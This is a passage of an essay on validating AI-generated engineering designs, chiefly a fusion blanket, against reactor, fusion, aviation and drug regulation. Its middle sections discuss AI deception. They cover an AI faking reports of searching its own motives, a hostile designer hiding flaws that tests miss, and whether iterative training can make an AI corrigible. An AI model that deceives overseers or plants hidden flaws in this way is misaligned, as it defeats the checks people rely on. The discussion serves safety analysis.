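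Understanding did not prevent this either. The engineers knew how guessing and caches worked, and cryptographers had known since the 1990s that timing can reveal secrets. For a long time, too few people connected these facts, and then several groups did so independently within about a year. Engineers' knowledge of the processors then helped them separate the operating system's memory from that of other programs and restrict some of the guessing, although this slowed computers down. A team with a processor it didn't understand could have confirmed the leak by running the attack, but would have had a harder time working out what to change.

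### Is checking easier than designing?

Many people who hope to use AI for difficult work rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Wentworth disputes this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the idea comes from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, as a completed sudoku is. He argues that calling checking easier for such problems is therefore not very informative.

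His counterexample concerns computer programs that eventually stop. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that people don't need to judge every possible program. If he asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one he receives will stop, he can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile that barely exceeds six inches is hard to judge, but he can ask for a taller one.

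Engineers could use this approach with an AI's blanket, and it would probably prevent many mistakes. Another commenter describes a similar practice on the web, where many sites accept only a simple format that cannot contain harmful instructions, because it is hard to check that a stranger's code is harmless. A fusion team could likewise demand familiar steels and a blanket with no practical way to add uranium. But a team that sent back every design it could not follow would never build the kind of plant in question here.

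Wentworth's main argument is that proving a design has no flaws requires covering every case, while one example is enough to prove that a flaw exists. He says that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel qualified to review if they faced execution for missing an error. Christiano replied that under that rule nobody would be qualified to write papers either, and that a reasonable chance of catching a fault is enough for delegating work to AI. That seems right when a missed fault leads to a repair, but it is less reassuring for a plant in which one missed fault could do lasting harm. A hostile designer could also include a flaw that appears only under conditions the tests don't cover.

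Christiano's best point is probably that it may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that a particular flaw exists. People could therefore use one AI to find faults in another's work and check each fault themselves. Jan Leike, another AI safety researcher, makes the same argument about bugs in large programs in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

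Spectre and Meltdown are good examples of flaws that escaped notice for years but that other experts could confirm quickly by running an attack. If an AI critic had suggested in 2000 that experts try timing the cache, they could easily have checked the suggestion.

One commenter asked how this process would ever end. An AI points out a flaw, people fix it, and the AI points out another. When it reports no more flaws, people still have to decide whether to believe that none are left. If a design has ten flaws and the AI has a 90% chance of finding each one, it has only a 35% chance of finding all ten. A second AI whose misses are unrelated to the first's would raise this to 90%, but one that misses the same flaws would add nothing.

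Christiano asked for examples of flaws that are hard to recognise even after someone has pointed them out. He had looked at entries in a contest for programs with deliberately hidden faults, and found that people without special training could recognise the faults fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth answered that if hard-to-recognise flaws were common, people would mostly miss them, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano replied that people could still look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and could study programs where an actual attack can confirm the flaw.

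His proposal is better than leaving the question to intuition. But in fusion, for example, anyone can understand an AI critic's claim that a weld will crack after long irradiation, while confirming it could take years. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a simpler example, a new diet that takes seconds to propose and years to test. AI critics would therefore help most with flaws that a calculation or a short experiment can demonstrate. For failures that appear late, they could at least tell the team what to measure.

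The two men are also partly answering different questions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and uses his refrigerator, keyboard and other belongings to explain why he disagrees. Christiano's claim in the earlier thread was weaker, and he accepted that checking is sometimes the harder task. Which task is harder matters little to someone approving a fusion power plant, because checking the design could be a thousand times easier than inventing it and still be beyond anyone's ability.

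### Careful iteration

In October 2025, AI safety researcher Max Harms published *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth's pessimism about trial and error. Harms considers an AI that is roughly as capable as a large team of very clever people and behaves well in situations like those in its training. Harms asks whether its developers could improve it step by step until it was fully corrigible, meaning that it reliably accepts correction and lets people shut it down.

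Both men think the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail. Wentworth is sure that it would fail, while Harms is not. Harms imagines very cautious developers who control how many copies run, read the AI's reasoning, examine its internal workings and set traps for bad behaviour. He groups the dangers into three and gives each a rough chance of causing disaster: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what the developers want. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

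0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

He describes this as thinking aloud, and the figure depends entirely on his guesses.

Wentworth objects that training rewards only the AI's outputs. An AI that produces convincing reports of searching its own mind for bad motives would score as well as one that had really searched, and faking might be easier. Harms compares this to teaching algebra. A student who passes a test may be cheating or may have memorised tricks, but a teacher can take away any devices, set harder problems and ask for explanations. Each further success is some evidence that the student understands.

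Wentworth replies that when people cannot observe what they care about and measure something related instead, they are usually not measuring what they think they are measuring. They may understand the situation so poorly that the result is as likely to mislead them as to help. He would ignore such evidence.

The danger of deception mostly does not carry over to physical machines, because a steel wall cannot detect a test and change its behaviour to pass. Control software is an exception, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed, and a search can favour designs that only look good on a test rig. The danger of sudden jumps carries over in a weaker form. A blanket does not gain new abilities overnight, but its behaviour can change sharply at a new scale or power, as the B Reactor's did.

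Wentworth's warning about measurement carries over best. De Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet, for example, was misleading. Yet Wentworth's advice to ignore such evidence seems too strong for machines, because engineers can often check an indirect measurement against a direct one, as investigators did when they tested an ordinary Comet. AI developers can't do the same for an AI's motives, because they have no direct measurement of them.

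Harms also asks whether plenty of fields make progress despite problems like these. Wentworth mostly disagrees, saying that successful fields have ways around them, such as markets in which enough customers can recognise a bad product, and that fields without such protection tend to stagnate or fake their progress. Customers of a fusion plant would notice blackouts and high prices, which would push developers to fix unreliable blankets. The market would do little about plutonium, because the people in danger would not be the plant's customers. Leaded gasoline likewise ran engines smoothly and sold well for decades despite harming public health.

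## What do regulators and engineers require besides tests?

A fusion plant's customers have little reason to check whether it endangers other people, so regulators have to. Most of their rules are the same whether a person or an AI produced the design. The rules set out when tests are enough, when analysis can replace a test, and what has to continue after approval.

### The prototype rule for reactors

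An American rule for fission reactors, 10 CFR 50.43(e), comes closest to letting people accept a design by building and testing it. It covers commercial designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed before 1997, and designs with simplified, passive or other innovative safety features. eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* gives two routes to approval. The first has three conditions:

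- Analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these has demonstrated how each safety feature performs.
- The same kinds of evidence show that the safety features affect one another only in acceptable ways.
- Enough data exist to check the analytical tools behind the safety analysis, over a sufficient range of normal operation, temporary disturbances and specified accidents.

The second route is acceptable testing of a prototype plant over the same range. For both routes, this range includes equilibrium core conditions, the steady pattern of fresh and used fuel that a reactor reaches after several refuellings. The NRC can restrict the prototype's location and operation, or require extra safety features, to protect people during the tests. A scale model would not qualify, because the eCFR defines a prototype plant as similar to the first or standard plant "in all features and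 size".

The prototype route is difficult to use for a design that nobody understands, even though it does not mention analysis. Someone has to specify the accidents and decide what range of conditions is sufficient, which is hard without knowing how the design could fail. The NRC also has to license the prototype before anyone has tested it, so the applicant needs other evidence that the tests will be safe.

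No commercial reactor appears to have won approval this way. Atomic Insights' *Can prototype nuclear reactors be licensed in the US under current rules?* says nobody was pursuing the route "yet", and cites the US Navy's full-scale prototypes as a precedent. Commercial developers have preferred the first route. Westinghouse tested the AP600 reactor's passive cooling system on a quarter-height model with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, and used the results to check its computer codes. The NRC's *Testing Needs and Prototype Plants* describes 2017 guidance on when a developer might need a prototype.

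A new rule may give demonstration reactors a larger role. Department of Energy (2015) had suggested that one demonstration reactor could reduce the uncertainty in licensing later reactors of the same type. In October 2026 the NRC finalised 10 CFR 50.43(f), which lets applicants cite an earlier authorisation by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants must show how that authorisation satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any changes in the design, its hazards, its site or its safety assumptions. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that guidance for applicants took effect on 23 November.

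In April, the NRC (2026) proposed making an earlier authorisation a third option alongside the other two. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), with other campaign groups, objected that this changed the safety standard. The final rule instead treats the authorisation as a way to show that a design meets 50.43(e). According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC changed the wording to make clear that standards would stay the same, and promised to keep its reviews independent. Keeping that promise depends on the NRC's staff, and one of its commissioners told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced.

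Developers can also choose a newer set of rules, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Part 53 combines analysis, test programmes, prototype testing and operating experience. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that it also gives a central place to probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a plant could fail and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be. The assessment must cover risks from novel fuels, coolants and configurations. Engineers would have trouble even listing the ways an opaque design could fail.

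### Fusion machines

None of these reactor rules would apply to the fusion plants that companies now plan. NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) proposes to license the radioactive material in a fusion machine under Part 30, which also covers industrial gauges and irradiators. Orrick's *NRC Proposed Fusion Rule Further Clarifies Path for Commercial Deployment* (2026) points out that this approach focuses on the materials rather than on the machine as a complex engineered system.

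An applicant would have to provide:

- a general description of the machine;
- a summary of its operating and emergency procedures for radiation safety;
- details of the radiation safety organisation and training;
- plans for inspection and maintenance;
- a method for keeping track of radioactive material.

An applicant with an unusual machine could instead describe how it differs from the machines the rule is written for and explain why it would still be safe. The proposal does not require applicants to test a prototype or show that the machine will produce electricity.

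The NRC justifies this light approach by assuming that near-term fusion machines contain no material that could sustain a chain reaction, that fusion stops by itself if something goes wrong, and that the hot structures need no active cooling to keep radioactive material inside. It also assumes that a credible accident would expose a person off site to less than 10 millisieverts, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan. An applicant that can't show the dose would stay at or below that level needs an emergency plan for the surrounding area.

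These assumptions concern the physics and the amount of material, so an engineer could check most of them without knowing why the cooling channels double back. The amount of tritium is less certain. Companies told the NRC to expect about 5 to 10 million curies, or roughly half a kilogram to a kilogram, while NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power* gives an expected inventory below 100 grams.

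The NRC also reasons that fusion machines do not need international safeguards because they do not use or produce nuclear material. Safeguards would apply automatically if an operator irradiated uranium in the blanket. But in the scenario that Glaser and colleagues simulated, the operator adds the uranium secretly, so the safeguards could not help until someone noticed.

The NRC had planned to publish the final rule in October 2026 but was still working on it in August, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). Congress set a deadline of the end of 2027. Forty states license most nuclear materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. In June 2026 Tennessee became the first state with a rule specifically for fusion, though Massachusetts and Washington had already approved fusion projects under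 general rules.

Britain made a similar choice in the Energy Act 2023, which exempts fusion plants from the nuclear site licence that a fission plant needs. The Health and Safety Executive oversees the safety of workers and the public, and environmental regulators issue permits for radioactive waste and discharges. An operator has to assess the radiation risks before starting work and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. This means taking a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That comparison is hard to make for an opaque blanket, because nobody can predict what would happen if engineers straightened a channel to make it safer.

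In both countries, investors and insurers have to judge for themselves whether a plant will run reliably.

### Aircraft and medicines

Aircraft makers face many more compulsory tests. Under US rules, an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine must fly for at least 300 hours to check its reliability. An engine maker must release a fan blade at full speed and show that the casing contains it. Before selling an airliner with more than 44 seats, the manufacturer must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can accept a mix of analysis and testing instead of a full demonstration.

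The rules for airliners allow a manufacturer to show a structure's strength by analysis alone only if experience has shown that the method is reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer has to test the structure under load. An AI-designed wing unlike any earlier one would therefore need physical tests. But for the rarest catastrophic failures, manufacturers have to rely on analysis, because they can't do a billion hours of test flying before they sell the first aircraft.

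The FAA can approve an airliner before its full-scale fatigue test is complete. Until the test ends, no aircraft may fly more than half as many cycles as the test article has accumulated. If the article has gone through 20,000 cycles, for example, aircraft in service have to stop at 10,000. Failures that take many cycles to develop should therefore appear in the ground test first.

The FAA also sets special conditions when an aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, as it did in 2007 for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. Boeing estimated that a battery would vent smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within nine days, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two failures by then would have been less than 1 in 20,000.

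The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 fleet in January 2013 after batteries failed on two aircraft. Investigators had not found the root cause when flights resumed that spring, but Boeing had put each battery in a steel enclosure that vented outside the aircraft. The FAA accepted containment in place of a complete explanation. It could do so because the batteries were small and engineers knew what a burning one would release.

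Drug regulators put even more weight on tests. A developer first studies toxicity in the laboratory and usually in animals, then runs trials in people. US law requires substantial evidence from well-controlled trials, usually two, that a drug works, but the developer does not have to know how it works. The maker of a generic copy usually has to show only that the same amount of the drug reaches the bloodstream at the same rate as with the original.

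The FDA, the American drug regulator, does require an explanation in one situation. Researchers cannot ethically infect volunteers to test a drug against something like anthrax, so the FDA can accept evidence from animals that the drug works. One condition is that scientists understand reasonably well how the poison or disease does harm and how the drug prevents it, because that knowledge has to support the step from animals to people. A fusion team similarly needs to understand the mechanism to apply results from a test rig to a plant.

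Testing before approval can also miss rare harms and harms that take a long time to appear. International guidelines for long-term drugs suggest that about 1,500 people should take a new drug before approval, with at least 100 of them taking it for a year. By the zero-failure bound, a harm that affects 1 person in 500 could go unseen among the 1,500, and a harm that takes a year to appear could go unseen even if it affects 3% of patients. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for over 18 months.

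Monitoring therefore continues in both industries. Aircraft makers have to report serious faults, and the FAA can order inspections, repairs or a grounding. Drug companies have to report serious unexpected side effects, and the FDA can require further studies.

### Should an AI's design face extra checks?

In *Workshop Summary Report*, Crill and Siegler (2026) describe a NASA astrophysics workshop held in March 2025. Its participants thought AI tools were ready to speed up instrument design and could find solutions beyond engineers' usual intuition. None of the workshop's five main suggestions was a separate validation process for AI-generated designs. Crill and Siegler call NASA's emphasis on reliability essential but add that it can hinder the adoption of new technology.

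Ryan McClelland of NASA, who gave one of the workshop's talks on AI, uses software to generate lightweight brackets and mounts that look a little like bones. NASA reported in 2023 that engineers check these parts with the agency's standard software and processes. This makes sense because the stress a bracket carries doesn't depend on who or what designed it.

"The same validation" can mean the same tests or the same confidence afterwards, and an unfamiliar design needs more tests than a familiar one to reach the same confidence. In the earlier example, two teams start with a 5% and a 50% chance of a hidden flaw. If each independent test finds 90% of serious flaws, the second team's design would have to pass two more tests than the first team's to justify at least as much confidence.

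Existing rules deal with novelty fairly well, although they don't mention AI. The reactor rule applies to designs that differ significantly from older ones, and the FAA's special conditions apply to novel features. But most engineering rules barely address how many candidates the submitted design was chosen from. Drug regulators have more experience with this kind of selection. They expect a company to say before a trial starts which result will count as success, so that it can't search the data afterwards for a favourable one.

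An engineering regulator could borrow that idea by asking how many designs the AI tried, which simulators and rigs were used to score them, and whether the final design has since passed a test that was not used in the search. A person who had searched thousands of designs with the same software should have to answer the same questions.

### Ways to need less understanding

Engineers have several practices that let a machine run safely although they don't know everything about it. Each one covers a particular gap.

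| Practice | What engineers can leave uncertain | What they still have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margins | The exact load or strength | Which loads matter |
| Known materials | The basic theory of how the material ages | That the plant's conditions match those of earlier tests |
| Separable modules | What happens inside each module | What passes between modules |
| Passive shutdown | What started the accident | What energy and radioactive material remain |
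| Steel samples inside the reactor | How fast the steel will age | That the samples age in the same way as the part |
| Inspection intervals | When a crack will start | Where to look, and how fast cracks grow |
| Slow expansion of a fleet | Which late failures the design has | How to recognise the first one |

Airliners have to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and building codes use similar safety factors. If engineers' estimates of the load have a standard deviation of 15%, the true load will exceed the estimate by more than half in about one in 2,300 designs. That figure covers only ordinary errors in a load the engineers have thought of. Hanford's spare fuel channels worked because they happened to be the right kind of margin.

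Dividing a plant into modules helps if engineers can measure everything that passes between them, such as coolant, heat and tritium. Engineers can then close a valve to isolate a leaking module, whatever is wrong inside it. A design whose parts all depend on one another has no useful boundaries, so people might have to ask the AI for simple connections and accept a less efficient plant.

Passive shutdown works whatever the cause of an accident. The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations requires the physics of a power reactor's core to counteract a rapid rise in the reaction. In April 1986, engineers tested a related effect at Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho. With the reactor at full power, they blocked the automatic shutdown and turned off the main coolant pumps. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the power fell without anyone intervening. A fusion plasma goes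 out even more readily, but the magnets still store energy, the walls still contain tritium, and some liquid metals burn in air or react with water.

Operators of fission reactors keep capsules containing samples of vessel steel between the core and the vessel wall, where the samples receive more neutrons than the wall does. Technicians later break the samples to measure how brittle the steel has become. If the samples receive neutrons three times as fast as the wall, those removed after ten years show roughly how brittle the wall will be after 30. This would work less well for a fusion plant's first wall, because it already faces the plasma and no sample could receive neutrons much faster. Samples near the plasma could receive neutrons faster than the vacuum vessel, but they would also accumulate more helium than the vessel for the same amount of damage.

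Inspection intervals depend on how quickly a crack grows after it becomes detectable. In the earlier fatigue example, a crack spends 91% of the part's life reaching one millimetre. If the part lasts 44,000 cycles, or 11 years of two-hour pulses, inspectors who can detect a one-millimetre crack have about a year to find it. They have to know where to look, but if they check the right place twice in that year, with a 90% chance of detecting the crack each time, they would find 99% of such cracks, assuming their misses are independent.

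Expanding a fleet gradually limits how many copies share a flaw before it appears. If a flaw takes six years to show itself and the fleet starts with one plant and doubles every year, 64 plants will be running when the first one fails. Aviation regulators have expanded what they allow more carefully. Until 1985, American airlines generally had to keep twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport. The FAA then allowed 120 minutes, and later 180, for aircraft whose engines had a good enough record. In 1995 it gave the Boeing 777 the full 180 minutes from the start, after extra testing and analysis. This work could replace years of service because engineers knew a great deal about why engines fail.

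### A safety case for a new blanket

A safety case connects all this evidence. It starts with a claim about a stated use, breaks that into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. Where no test covers the plant's conditions, the safety case must include an argument that the existing results still apply or that a failure would be tolerable. Operating limits keep the plant within the range where the argument holds.

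A safety case can also just record what people already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

Suppose a company wants to run one plant with 100 of the AI's blanket modules. It has done the tests in the earlier timeline, including irradiating the steel to 20 dpa. It applies the aircraft rule and limits the modules to half the tested dose. If the first wall gains 15 dpa in a year at full power, the company could run the plant for eight months before replacing the modules. Its main claim is that no credible accident during this time would give anyone off site more than 10 millisieverts.

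| Supporting claim | Evidence or argument | Does a test support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The steel stays strong enough up to 10 dpa | Samples irradiated to 20 dpa with about the right amount of helium | Yes |
| 2. A new module does not leak at full heat and pressure | Full-size test without neutrons | Yes |
| 3. Bends and joints last as long as the steel | Irradiation of one section, and an integrated test of a few modules | Partly |
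| 4. All 100 modules will age like the few tested | Same drawings and suppliers, with inspection of every weld | **No test** |
| 5. A leak into the plasma stops the fusion reaction | Experience with many tokamaks | Yes |
| 6. Tritium trapped in the walls stays below a set limit | Calculation from small damaged samples | **No test** |
| 7. If every module failed at once, the dose off site would stay below 10 millisieverts | The tritium limit, and a calculation of how tritium spreads | **No test** |
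| 8. Engineers have found every important way the blanket can fail | Reviews by people and by other AI systems | **No test** |

No experiment could establish the eighth claim, so a sensible company would avoid depending on it. The seventh claim makes this possible, because if the public would be safe even after every module failed, the regulator does not need a complete list of the ways modules could fail. The safety calculation uses the amount of tritium, the weather and the distance to the nearest houses, and can be done without understanding the cooling channels.

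The seventh claim depends on the sixth, which is probably the weakest in the table. Nobody has measured how much tritium the damaged walls of a working power plant trap. The company could compare the tritium that enters and leaves the blanket, but the difference would be small relative to the flow. If the plant bred 100 grams a day and the instruments had a steady error of 1%, the uncertainty would reach 240 grams after eight months. The NRC acknowledges that nobody yet knows how uncertain such inventories will be.

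The company could reduce this uncertainty by removing one module after two months, at about 2.5 dpa, and measuring its tritium directly. If the module held more than the calculation predicted, the company would have to stop and revise the limit. If it held the expected amount, the plant could continue to 5 dpa and the company could remove another module. These modules would also show whether the bends and joints were ageing as expected. A second plant would have to wait for those results.
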